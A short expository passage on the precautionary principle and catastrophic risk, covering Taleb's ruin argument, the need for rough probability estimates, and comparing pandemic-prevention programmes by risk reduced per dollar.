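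Taleb and colleagues think ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when ruin is possible, and compare it to calculating the average winnings from Russian roulette. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin every year has a 63% chance of ruin within a century, and gains in other years cannot make up for ruin. Taleb and colleagues accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and reserve their strict form of precaution for dangers that multiply and threaten a whole system.

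But this still requires a judgement about probability. Almost any action, including the precaution itself, might conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, so a government that refused to accept any chance of ruin could not choose between acting and not acting. It has to decide which dangers are plausible enough to take seriously, which means estimating their chances at least roughly.

The size of the catastrophe matters less when the choice is between two ways of preventing it. Suppose one programme costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, while another costs $60 million and lowers it by 0.3. The first prevents twice as much risk per dollar, whether the pandemic would kill one million people or 100 million. A government with a fixed budget can decide which programme to fund first without knowing how large the pandemic would be. To set the budget, it still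 needs to know roughly how bad pandemics can get.
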